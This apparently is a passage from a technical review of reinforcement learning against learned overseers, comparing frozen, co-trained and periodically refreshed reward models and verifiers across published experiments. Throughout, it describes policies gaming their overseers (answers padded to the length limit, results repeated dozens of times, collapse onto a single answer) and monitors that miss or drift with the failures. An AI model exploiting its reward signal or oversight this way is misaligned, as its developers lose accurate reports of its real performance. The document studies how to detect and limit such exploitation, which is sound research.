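The run at 56% reached the highest accuracy of any run, then declined. By the end, 97% of its training answers hit the length limit, and the average answer stated its result 68 times, up from about twice at the start. The length correction is a likely cause, because it added as much as 0.129 to the reward of the longest answers. Comparing average scores would not have caught the problem, because the critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true share of right answers throughout. The critic's AUROC did fall, from 0.968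 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, as more of the answers it scored were unfinished.

The cutoff plausibly helped because a higher score adds no reward once an answer has passed. But the yes-or-no runs also had a stronger length correction than any continuous run, so the comparison does not fully isolate the cutoff's effect. A cutoff alone was not enough. In a 100-step run with a cutoff of 0.6 and no length correction, answers became 20% shorter and accuracy drifted down by about 4 points.

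### What the outcomes depend on

The table sets the main runs side by side. "Answer key" means that correct grades supplied part of the policy's reward.

| Run | How the policy learned from the frozen model | Answer key | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model on Game24 | By following gradients through an unlimited score | No | 1,500 iterations | Accuracy fell to 0.5% |
| Li and colleagues, correction at 56% | From a continuous score | No | 257 steps | Accuracy rose, then fell below its start |
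| Li and colleagues, yes or no | From a pass or fail | No | 310–378 steps | No clear loss of accuracy, but more wrong answers passed |
| Li and colleagues, half answer key | From a pass or fail | For half of the answers | 330 steps | No clear loss of accuracy, and fewer extra wrong answers passed |
| Prism | From examples that the judge selected | No | 38 updates | No missing images |

Two of these experiments directly compared freezing the overseer with updating it. Updating kept the flow model from failing on Game24 but badly degraded the image-and-text model in Prism. The source of the grades probably explains the difference. On Game24, a program correctly graded every answer that the critic learned from. Prism uses no outside grades, so nothing corrected the judge as it became more lenient. This explanation is an inference, because neither team tested the kind of update the other used.

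The runs have no common measure of how far the policy moved. Li and colleagues' policy probably moved little in the yes-or-no runs, since it had already trained for 700 steps. Even 300 more steps on the answer key raised its share of right answers in training only from 52.2% to 55.8%. The critic had also learned from policies up to 100 steps ahead of the one it later scored, and its AUROC averaged 0.96 on outputs from ten policies at different stages of the original run. The new policy may therefore have kept producing outputs that the critic could already score reliably. The team did not test this by starting from a very different policy.

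A small experiment with the flow model tests the effect of distance more directly. The team changed the policy's weights once, along the average direction that the frozen critic favored, and varied the size of the change as a fraction of the total distance a policy traveled during successful training. On Game24, a quarter of that distance raised accuracy by 4.2 points and half raised it by 4.4 points, but the full distance changed it by −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On Countdown, a similar arithmetic task, the full distance still raised accuracy by 3.9 points. A frozen critic's guidance can thus help over short distances but not longer ones, and the safe distance differs between tasks. However, one large step only roughly approximates many small ones, because the direction can change between small steps.

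**Reward form.** Li and colleagues' runs are the best evidence that a yes-or-no reward is safer than a continuous one, subject to the reservation about the length correction. A yes-or-no reward is still not safe in general, because a policy exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, which also gave yes-or-no verdicts.

**Access to a reference answer.** In one run, Li and colleagues graded a random half of the answers with the answer key instead of the critic. Among the answers the critic still graded, the pass rate ended 2.6 points above the share that were correct, about half the gap in the runs without the key. This is direct evidence that grading some answers with the key reduces exploitation of a frozen critic, though it comes from a single run.

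If every problem has an answer key, developers can leave the frozen model out of the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a policy to revise its answers after reading a frozen verifier's comments, while the answer key alone set the reward. The policy's accuracy on first attempts at hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, and the same amount of extra training without the comments did not improve it. A misleading comment could waste an attempt, but the policy could not earn reward by fooling the verifier. The result shows a safe way to use a frozen verifier, but it does not test how well one resists exploitation when its judgments set the reward.

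The flow model's policy was still getting 78% of its training answers right at iteration 250, so a run that ended there would probably have counted as evidence for freezing the overseer. Li and colleagues' longest yes-or-no run lasted 378 steps, which are not directly comparable with the flow model's iterations. But the number of wrong answers that passed had grown in their runs by step 300, and nobody has trained their policy long enough to find out whether its accuracy would fall.

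## Updating the overseer and the policy together

Co-training can correct an error in the overseer soon after the policy starts to exploit it, but it can also introduce new errors if the labels used for the updates are wrong. The source of the labels probably explains why updating the overseer helped on Game24 and did harm in Prism. Other experiments also suggest that the label source matters a great deal, though few measured exploitation directly.

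### One co-training step

A co-training step starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning step, in which the policy generates outputs, the overseer scores them, and the policy updates on the scores. A label source, such as an answer key, then provides labels for some or all of the outputs. The overseer trains briefly on the new labels, and the next batch uses both updated models.

The overseer and the policy can be updated in either order. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update the overseer first and then use it to rescore the same outputs, so the policy never learns from outdated scores.

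Even with perfect labels, co-training reacts to exploits rather than preventing them. Suppose each overseer update uses 256 labeled outputs. An exploit that makes up one output in 10,000 will appear in about one of every 39 updates. Once it makes up 1% of outputs, it will appear two or three times per update on average. The overseer therefore has few examples of an exploit to learn from until the policy produces it fairly often.

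### Update ratio, learning rates and old outputs

If the overseer updates too rarely, its judgments can become outdated as the policy changes. If it updates too often, the policy has to adapt to constantly changing rewards, and a discriminator can become too strong for the policy to learn from. *RL Tango* (2025) updates the policy three times for each verifier update because the policy improved more slowly than the verifier. At that ratio, with about 256 outputs per verifier update, an exploit that occurs in one of every 10,000 outputs would appear in the verifier's training batches once every 117 policy steps on average. Some schedules instead update a discriminator only when its accuracy falls below a set level.

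The learning rates determine how much each update changes the models. Tango uses the same rate for the overseer and the policy. Wang, Wu and colleagues give the main part of the overseer a rate 20 times lower than the policy's, to preserve what it learned from preference data. Raising that rate tenfold changed the overseer's average accuracy on six benchmarks by at most 0.3 points. Those benchmarks are fixed, so the result is weak evidence about which rate best limits exploitation.

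Developers can also replay old outputs when they update the overseer. Without replay, once the policy stops producing an exploit, the overseer gets no more examples of it and could drift back to rewarding it. Labels from people or an answer key stay valid when replayed, because a wrong answer remains wrong, but the overseer's own past labels may preserve judgments it has since corrected. Tango and the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues both train the overseer only on the current policy's outputs, without replay.

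### Cooper: labels from a precise rule

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a co-trained overseer with a frozen copy and with Math-Verify, a hand-written rule-based program. The overseer is a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that reads a math problem, the reference answer and a solution, then estimates the probability that the solution is right. Before policy training, it learned from about 58,700 solutions by 11 language models. The team kept only solutions on which Math-Verify agreed with a language-model judge. The overseer then scored 89.4% on the VerifyBench benchmark, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

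The rule makes mostly one kind of mistake:

| | Rule accepts | Rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (549) | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong answers (549) | 15 | 534 |

The overseer's precision is 96% (345 of 360 accepted answers are right), but its recall is only 63% (it accepts 345 of the 549 right answers). An acceptance is therefore a reliable label, but a rejection is much less reliable because 28% of the rejected answers are right.

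Cooper uses the rule's acceptances to update the overseer. At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem and learns from the overseer's scores through GRPO. For the positive example, Cooper then randomly picks one of the solutions that the rule accepts. A helper model creates the negative example by rewriting that solution to end in a wrong answer. If the rule still accepts the result, the helper rewrites it again. The overseer then trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss, which widens the gap between the two scores.

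If the rule accepts none of the solutions, Cooper skips the problem for that update. The helper is the same model that the policy started from, so it brings in no outside knowledge.

This procedure has two weak points. The check on negatives relies on the rule to reject wrong answers, so a rewrite that keeps the right answer in an unfamiliar format would count as wrong. The overseer also never trains on the policy's own wrong answers, which include any exploits. It learns only to score a solution lower when its final answer is wrong. This may defeat many exploits if they work by reducing the final answer's effect on the overseer's score, but Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

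They trained two small policies on 10,000 problems, going over the set ten times. The last column is the mean of the five benchmark scores.

| Policy and source of reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Math Odyssey | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no training | 74.10 | 84.60 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 39.33 | 54.57 |
| Frozen overseer | 30.78 | 72.04 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 11.89 | 29.17 |
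| Rule | 76.44 | 87.26 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 42.83 | 57.48 |
| Co-trained overseer | 77.02 | 87.65 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 44.17 | 58.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, no training | 50.39 | 71.33 | 29.58 | 6.41 | 34.77 | 38.50 |
| Frozen overseer | 36.32 | 59.35 | 20.70 | 0.22 | 7.39 | 24.80 |
| Rule | 56.56 | 72.24 | 34.20 | 7.95 | 40.02 | 42.19 |
| Co-trained overseer | 57.14 | 73.45 | 34.88 | 8.02 | 39.98 | 42.69 |

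The paper gives an average of 38.91 for the Qwen policy with the frozen overseer, but the policy's five scores average 29.17, so the collapse was worse than the published average suggests. The paper's text also describes the MATH500 score falling from 58% to below 52% around step 120, a smaller drop than the final score of 29.70 implies. Either the decline continued or the two figures come from different checkpoints.

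Around the same step, the reward from the frozen overseer jumped to nearly 1, so the policy was exploiting the overseer. In the co-trained run, the reward stayed around 0.5 while accuracy kept improving. Since updating the overseer was the only planned difference between the runs, this is good evidence that co-training prevented the exploitation.

The co-trained overseer's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7%, varying by less than half a point, so the updates evidently did not damage its general ability to check answers. But the stable score can't explain why co-training worked, because the frozen overseer's accuracy was also constant, at 89.4%, and the policy still exploited that overseer.

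Co-training beat the rule alone by only 0.54 points with Qwen and 0.50 with Llama, differences small enough to come from chance variation between training runs. When Hong and colleagues converted the co-trained overseer's scores to yes or no, the lead with Qwen shrank to 0.38 points. Training on the rule alone, which also supplied the anchor labels, never collapsed. Cooper's results therefore show that updates can keep a learned overseer usable, but not that this task needed one. Co-training would be more valuable where a rule can confirm some right answers but rejects too many other right ones to serve as the reward. Hong and colleagues suggest such uses but don't test any.

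### RL Tango: an answer key for both models

Tango's verifier judges each step of a math solution and then gives an overall verdict. The policy's reward has two parts. The answer key gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier gives each of the solution's K steps either 1/K or −1/K. After normalizing each part, Tango combines them as

A = (1 − α) × A_answer + α × A_steps

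With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, so the verifier has the most influence early in training, when detailed guidance is most useful, and very little later, when exploitation is more likely.

The verifier also trains by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 when its overall verdict matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. It never receives labels for individual steps, so its step judgments improve only as a side effect of learning to reach the right verdict.

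Tango begins training with a 40-step warm-up for the verifier. The two models then alternate, with three policy steps for each verifier step, until the policy has taken 200 steps. Because most early solutions were wrong, the verifier quickly learned to call everything incorrect. Tango prevents this by weighting right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their numbers. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

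The policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same number of GRPO steps on the answer key alone. That comparison combines the effects of step-by-step rewards and co-training, which a smaller experiment separates. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models learned to join the last letters of a list of words, a task where a program can check every step. Updating both models gave the best policy. With a frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 steps, then improved as the weight shifted toward the answer key, but it still ended up worse than a policy trained without a verifier.

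The frozen verifier in that test had trained for only a few dozen steps, mostly to learn the output format, so it was immature from the start. The result shows that updates can improve an immature overseer. It is weaker evidence about staleness or exploitation, especially since α left the policy little to gain from fooling the verifier late in training.

Tango also froze the policy and updated only the verifier. The verifier improved at first and then leveled off, probably because the policy kept producing the same kinds of solution.

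### Other overseers that learn from outcomes

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduced PRIME, an earlier method that also relies on final outcomes. Its overseer gives a reward for every token, but the labels cover only whether the whole answer was right. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the overseer on the batch the policy has just produced, and the policy's reward combines the token rewards with the outcome.

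PRIME needs tasks with checkable outcomes. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried it on open-ended chat, where answers are not simply right or wrong. A Qwen3-4B policy's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 50.0% before reinforcement learning to 43.4% after it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, mix outcomes with the overseer's own opinion. Their policies are agents that take many steps, such as operating a computer or playing a text game. The overseer votes three times on each step, with 1 for good and −1 for bad. The label for the step is

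R = O + λ × (average vote)

where O is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Each vote then earns R times its own value. Suppose an attempt fails and the votes on one step are 1, 1 and −1, an average of 1/3. With λ = 1, the default, R is −2/3 and the overseer learns to vote −1. With λ = 4, R is +1/3 and the overseer learns to trust its own majority.

There is a reason to give the votes some weight, because a good step can belong to a failed attempt. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared three values of λ for the overseer's labels in the text game:

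| λ | Agreement with a stronger model on single steps | Accuracy in predicting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 62.4% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 60.2% |

Giving the overseer's own votes more weight seems to have made it better at judging steps and worse at predicting outcomes. But as the paper describes the algorithm, the first two settings should train the overseer identically. In both, the outcome decides every split vote, and the algorithm then rescales the rewards for each step, which removes any difference in their size. The 3.7-point difference between these two settings may therefore be chance, so the smaller differences at λ = 4 are weak evidence that the weight has an effect.

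Improving the overseer sometimes improved the policy only slightly. In a coding version of the experiment, the overseer wrote unit tests. Updating it raised the share of correct tests from 27.8% to 73.3% on the LiveBench benchmark, but the policy's score rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%.

### Overseers that label for themselves

Some methods update the overseer without outside labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which trains the overseer to prefer the output it scored highest for a prompt over the one it scored lowest. The overseer also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activations behind each output, as input, which gives it some new information about how the policy is changing. R2M updates only the overseer's final scoring layer and the part that processes the hidden states.

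The accuracy of R2M's overseer on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. The hidden states seem to matter. In a summarization test, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also updated the scoring layer on the overseer's own labels without using the hidden states. The policy's win rate was 67.0%, compared with 75.2% with a frozen overseer and 81.0% with R2M. The overseer's own labels may not have caused the drop, however, because extra training on existing preference labels also lowered the win rate, to 66.3%.

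Wang, Wu and colleagues show how training on the highest- and lowest-scored answers can go wrong. A policy asked for the topic of a passage answered "Color cinematography" once and "Color motion-picture photography" another time. Both answers are right, but the overseer scored them 7.469 and 7.719. Training on this pair would teach the policy to prefer the second.

The paper's own method, SAVE, compares each output's score with the score predicted for the prompt. The predicted score here was 5.375, so both answers count as good. At first, SAVE ignores outputs whose scores are within 1.1 of the prediction, but this margin shrinks to zero by halfway through training.

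SAVE raised the overseer's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% with a Qwen3-4B policy. A simpler version, which replaced the prediction with the actual average score of the sampled outputs, lowered it to 68.6%. This change seems minor, since the prediction is trained to match that average. Self-made labels can therefore help, but the results are sensitive to small design choices.

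In the most direct comparison of a frozen and an updated verifier, no outside labels were involved. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, use one model as both policy and verifier and take its own majority vote as the answer key. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the treatment depends on how many of the answers agree:

- **At least 60% agree.** The majority answer becomes the label for both the policy and the verifier.
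- **Between 40% and 60% agree.** The majority answer becomes the label for the policy only.
- **Less than 40% agree.** The verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. Among those it accepts more than half of the time, the most common becomes the label. If it accepts none, the model skips the problem.

The verifier loses more reward for accepting an answer that disagrees with the label than for rejecting one that matches it. Its error rate rose above 0.35 when the team stopped updating it, but fell to a negligible level with updates. Accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition problems, was 9.8% without updates and 18.2% with them, and the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 28.8% and 47.0%, respectively.

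The benchmark results are more convincing than the error rates. Only about 70% of the labels were correct by the end of training. If the error rates measure disagreement with those labels, they could fall without the verifier becoming more accurate. The benchmarks use true answers, and the updated verifier gave better results on all five tested.

The table compares frozen and updated overseers in four of these experiments.

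| Method | Labels for the overseer | Test of the policy | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAnything* | Outcomes and its own votes | Text game | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| R2M | Its own scores | Summarization | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| SAVE | Its own scores | AlpacaEval 2 | 51.7% | 53.3% |
| Li, Shan and colleagues | Majority votes | AIME25 | 9.8% | 18.2% |

Policies scored better in every comparison when the overseer was updated too, even without outside labels. But none of these comparisons tracked the gap between the proxy and the true reward, so exploitation may not have fallen. R2M's higher training rewards are not evidence of less exploitation either, because its updates push the overseer toward more extreme scores.

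### When agreement rises and accuracy does not

The main objection to co-training is that an overseer taught by its own judgments, or by the policy's, can drift along with the policy. The two models agree more and more while the outputs get no better. The loss for self-made preference pairs shows why. If g is the gap between the higher and lower scores, then

loss = −log σ(g), and its slope is −(1 − σ(g))

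The slope is negative at every g and doesn't depend on which output is truly better, so training always widens the gap. For the two cinematography answers, g is 0.25 and the slope is −0.44.

Training the overseer on its own labels can still help when its errors are scattered, since the many correct pairs may outweigh the few wrong ones. Exploits are a harder case because the overseer makes the same error every time and the policy produces the affected outputs more often.

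Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A vote among 64 of its answers picks the right one only about 4% of the time. Training the policy on the vote then raises its agreement with the vote from 60% toward 100% and lowers its accuracy from 40% toward zero.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes training runs in which the self-assessed reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell, often until the model gave every problem the same answer. The collapse appeared only when the model trained on many problems. Ding attributes this to the problems sharing the model's weights, so that a change that favors an answer to one problem can favor it for others too. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring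 it brought the collapse back. The theory also predicts no collapse if the model starts out confident. These models have no separate overseer, so they are an extreme case of an overseer that follows its policy.

The usual response is to use anchor labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) replaced some majority-vote labels with true ones, mostly on problems where the vote was wrong. This substantially reduced collapse across several models and tasks, though one model still tended to collapse without a KL penalty. The experiment used the true answers to decide which problems to label, so it shows how much well-chosen labels can help but doesn't show how to find those problems.

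Labels from a more independent source can also help, even if nobody has verified them. In *Co-RL* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model labeled each other's training problems. Both finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than when they trained on their own votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy. Training stayed stable on two datasets where three self-rewarding methods collapsed. The labels also became more accurate over time, while those from a frozen copy barely improved. Neither approach protects against errors that the policy shares with the model labeling its data.

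A few anchor labels may not be enough if self-made labels outnumber them. Suppose an overseer accepts an exploit 95% of the time. An answer key supplies 10% of the labels for that exploit, always marking it wrong, and the overseer supplies the rest. If the overseer's labels are probabilities, each full retraining multiplies its acceptance rate by 0.9, and the rate drops below 50% after seven rounds. If the overseer rounds its labels to yes or no, it marks the exploit right every time, and each retraining leaves the acceptance rate at 90%. The key would then have to supply more than half of the labels to change the verdict. This calculation ignores what the overseer learns from other outputs, but it suggests giving anchor labels much more weight than self-made ones, or dropping self-made labels for any kind of output where anchor labels contradict them.

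Held-out checks can also reveal when an overseer is unreliable. When Li, Shan and colleagues compared rewards with the true answers, they found that only about 40% of the rewards from plain majority voting were correct late in training, compared with more than 80% for their own method. Without the true answers, they would have seen only that the votes increasingly agreed.

A co-trained overseer should be tested on both a fixed test set and fresh outputs, and trained on neither. A fall in accuracy on the fixed set means the updates have made the overseer worse. The labels for both tests should come from a different source than the anchor labels. About 4% of the answers that Cooper's rule accepted on VerifyBench were wrong, and an overseer that learned to accept the same answers would appear to make no errors if the rule also supplied the test labels.

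## Refreshing the overseer in rounds

Developers with an answer key can label outputs after every policy update, but people usually cannot provide labels that often. Developers who rely on human labels therefore often refresh the overseer in rounds instead of co-training it.

### The refresh cycle

A refresh cycle has four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two or more outputs for each prompt in a set.
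2. People, or a model standing in for them, compare or grade the outputs.
3. The overseer trains on the new labels, usually together with older ones.
4. A policy trains against the updated overseer, whose weights stay fixed until the next cycle.

The period is the number of labels or policy updates between refreshes. A short period gives the policy less time to exploit any one version of the overseer but requires more retraining.

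Developers also decide which old labels to keep. Reusing old labels takes no new labeling work, and they serve the same purpose as replay in co-training. But they make up a growing share of the training data, and many describe outputs the policy may never write again.

Each retraining of the overseer can start from its previous weights or its original ones, and the same choice applies to the policy. Continuing from the policy's latest weights keeps what it has learned, including any exploits. Restarting from the model that existed before reinforcement learning removes those exploits, but also means repeating the useful training.

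### From continuous labeling to weekly rounds

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) kept collecting labels while a summarization policy trained, so the reward model learned from the policy's recent outputs. For comparison, they trained another policy against a reward model that had seen only the original language model's outputs. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time, and the other policy's summaries were often inaccurate. The two approaches worked about equally well for continuing a text in a given style.

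Collecting all labels in advance made training much simpler. Working in rounds is a compromise in which labelers can review a large batch of recent outputs at once and the overseer still learns from them.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic updated their preference model in rounds. The model was least reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of labeled outputs in that range. A policy trained to maximize the score produces such outputs, so they had crowdworkers compare them, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained new preference models and policies about once a week. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they collected comparisons of outputs from several versions of the policy at once.

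Crowdworkers clearly preferred the refreshed policy to one trained only on the original data. But the refreshed policy also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One policy's preference model learned from about 44,000 original comparisons. The other's learned from about 15,000 comparisons each from the original data, best-of-n sampling and refreshed policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the newer data.

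The test shows that newer comparisons can help even when the total number does not grow. It does not separate the effect of the refreshed policies from that of best-of-n sampling. It also does not show that refreshing ended exploitation, because crowdworkers' ratings did not match the preference model's predictions even for the refreshed policies.

How well a refresh works also depends on what the labelers are asked to judge. In an earlier stage of the project, many policies answered every remotely sensitive question in the same exaggerated way, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These answers already scored near the top in the harmlessness comparisons. More comparisons of the same kind might not have helped, because crowdworkers were choosing the more harmful of two responses, which taught the preference model what to avoid but little about what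 a good response looks like. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

Meta's Llama 2 project also collected new human labels on recent outputs and used them to update its reward model. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) credit both projects with showing that repeated rounds can significantly improve a model. They add that neither project fully released its data and training details, so outsiders can't easily tell which settings mattered.

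### When accuracy falls on newer outputs

Bai and colleagues' final preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the original models, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from refreshed policies. They say agreement fell because better outputs are harder to tell apart. Staleness is probably not the main reason, since the model had trained on all three kinds of data. A gate that requires the same accuracy in every round could therefore reject an overseer that is fully up to date.

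One way to distinguish the two causes is to measure accuracy on the same held-out fresh outputs before and after retraining the overseer. If retraining restores most of the lost accuracy, the overseer was stale. If it restores little, the new outputs may be harder to judge.

In a robotics experiment in *RoboCoEvo* (2026), an AI agent wrote programs to detect a robot policy's failures, and the policy then trained to avoid or recover from them. The programs' detection rate fell from at least 94% to between 54% and 72% on the failures that remained after training. It returned to its earlier level after the agent used these failures to revise the programs. The detectors were programs, not a learned reward model, but the result shows how far a detector's performance can fall in a single round of policy training.

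An overseer can miss a larger share of failures even as fewer failures get through in total. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a robot policy whose failures became rarer but harder for a fixed visual judge to spot. The judge accepted a larger share of one kind of failure, but fewer such failures in total. Suppose a policy fails 30% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of the failures, so that 3% of all attempts are accepted failures. If the policy's failure rate drops to 10% and the judge now accepts 20% of failures, accepted failures fall to 2% of all attempts. Developers need both the policy's failure rate and the share of failures the judge accepts to see whether the problem is growing.

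### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimization over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human labelers and also measured the true reward. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model chose between them. They trained a new reward model on these choices, always starting from the same base model, and then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They compared several settings, using eight random seeds for all but one, which had four.

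| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | All rounds, the latest round only, or an equal sample from every round |
| Source of the reward | The latest reward model, the average or minimum score of all rounds' models, or one model with their averaged weights |
| Policy's starting point | The supervised model from before reinforcement learning, the latest policy, or a mixture of the latest policy and its own starting point |

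The most reliable combination kept all the labels and restarted the policy from the supervised model. With these settings, the gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. For most methods, gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The benefit was clearest when the policy had moved far from its starting point. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the average gold score of first-round policies fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores at high KL divergence, whichever labels the reward model was trained on. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001. Policies under a stronger penalty would probably not move as far, so refreshing might make less difference.

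Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round it fell at first, as the policy began producing outputs like those most recently labeled, then rose as the policy moved further away from them. Each refreshed overseer therefore appears to have become outdated within its own round.

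But this measure can miss a serious error because it compares the overall spread of scores rather than the scores of individual outputs. If the gold scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, a reward model that ranks every output exactly backwards would have a discrepancy of zero. The gap in average scores and the agreement measures described earlier are therefore still needed.

#### Fresh labels or more labels

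Keeping all the labels gives the fourth-round reward model 4,000 comparisons, up from 1,000 in the first round. The other two options keep the number at 1,000, so they show the effect of fresh labels without an increase in quantity.

Both options prevented the collapse at high KL divergence. The reward model trained only on the latest labels had no more data than the one in the first round, yet the policy trained against it did much better, so fresh labels help even without more data. Sampling from every round worked slightly better than using only the latest round, and ensuring that the sample covered every prompt added little.

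Keeping all 4,000 comparisons raised the gold score further, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The extra gain probably came from the larger number of labels. It may be unusually large here because Gao and colleagues' reward models needed more than 1,000 comparisons to perform clearly better than chance.

Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's outputs, so we don't know how much of the total improvement more comparisons of this kind would have produced. The constant-size options show that fresh labels help, but not that they help more than the same number of extra labels on the starting policy's outputs.

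Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful than combining the labels from those rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly improved on using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or minimum score worked nearly as well by the fourth round as keeping all the labels. But each round's model then has to score every output, so scoring takes more compute as the number of rounds grows.

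#### Restarting the policy

Policies that continued from their latest weights often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. In the runs that sampled labels from every round, these policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model and trained with the same kind of labels improved in every round. The failure therefore seems to be due to the starting point rather than the quality of the labels.

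Wolf and colleagues attribute it partly to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. If the policy has settled on a narrow range of bad outputs, even a much better overseer has few good ones to reward.

The compromise between the two starting points was to average the weights:

next starting point = (1 − η) × previous starting point + η × latest policy

With η = 1, the policy continues from its latest weights, and with η = 0, it returns to where the previous round began. Policies with an intermediate value improved steadily on average, more so with the larger reward model, but those that had badly overoptimized did not recover. The KL penalty in these runs measures distance from the new starting point, so the total distance from the supervised model can grow every round even if each round stays within its limit.

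Restarting from the supervised model is the safest choice in these experiments, but it limits how far the policy can progress because each round has to repeat the earlier training. Developers who want to continue from a later policy should choose a checkpoint from before the true reward began to fall, so they need to measure the true reward and save checkpoints during the round.

The models are small, and the simulated labels lack the inconsistency that fatigue and changes of mind cause in human labels. The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment cannot reveal errors in the gold model's judgments that human labelers would have noticed.

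### How often to refresh

The shortest schedule updates the overseer after every batch of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared this with slower schedules on a 9-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the labelers. It converted its scores for two responses into the probability of choosing each, then chose at random according to those probabilities. Labels arrived in batches of 64, one per prompt.

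| Schedule | Responses the labeler compares | Reward model and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random responses from the starting policy | Train once, after all labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest retrained policy | Retrain from their starting weights every 400 batches, on all labels so far |
| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | Update after every batch |
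| Online with informative comparisons | The two of the 16 whose comparison is most uncertain | Update after every batch |

For the last schedule, the team added 100 small networks to the reward model, and each estimated which response the labeler would choose. The labeler then compared the two responses on which these estimates varied most. For example, when asked whether a comment on water intake was positive or negative, the policy gave some responses that differed only in wording. Choosing between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" teaches the reward model very little, but choosing between "positive" and "Neutral" can correct a mistake.

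With informative comparisons, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate the offline schedule reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues attribute large gains to both online updating and the choice of comparisons, but they do not say how much of the tenfold reduction came from each.

Even a precise split would not isolate the effect of keeping the overseer current. The online policy learns partly from the highest- and lowest-scored of its 16 responses, while the offline policy learns from random pairs. The online schedule also changes the formula for policy updates, described below. The two online schedules are easier to compare with each other because, apart from how they choose comparisons, they differ mainly in the second one's reward model, which has more complex final layers. Such layers did not improve the other schedules.

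The tenfold figure also doesn't compare online updating with refreshing in rounds. The periodic schedule first refreshes after 400 × 64 = 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still identical to the offline schedule.

The paper projects that the saving will grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million labels. It fits each schedule's win rate after n labels with the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

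where a and b are constants for that schedule. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b would have to be about 2.2 times as large with informative comparisons as it is offline. No run used more than about 200,000 labels, so the projection remains untested. The simulated labeler also calculated the win rates, which means that they would not reveal a policy that had learned to exploit the labeler's own errors.

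#### Why online runs deteriorated

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then declined sharply. Lowering the learning rate delayed the decline, and developers could also go back to an earlier checkpoint, but both remedies led to lower win rates. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant ε, the "affirmative nudge", to the signal that the policy learns from:

signal for response Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

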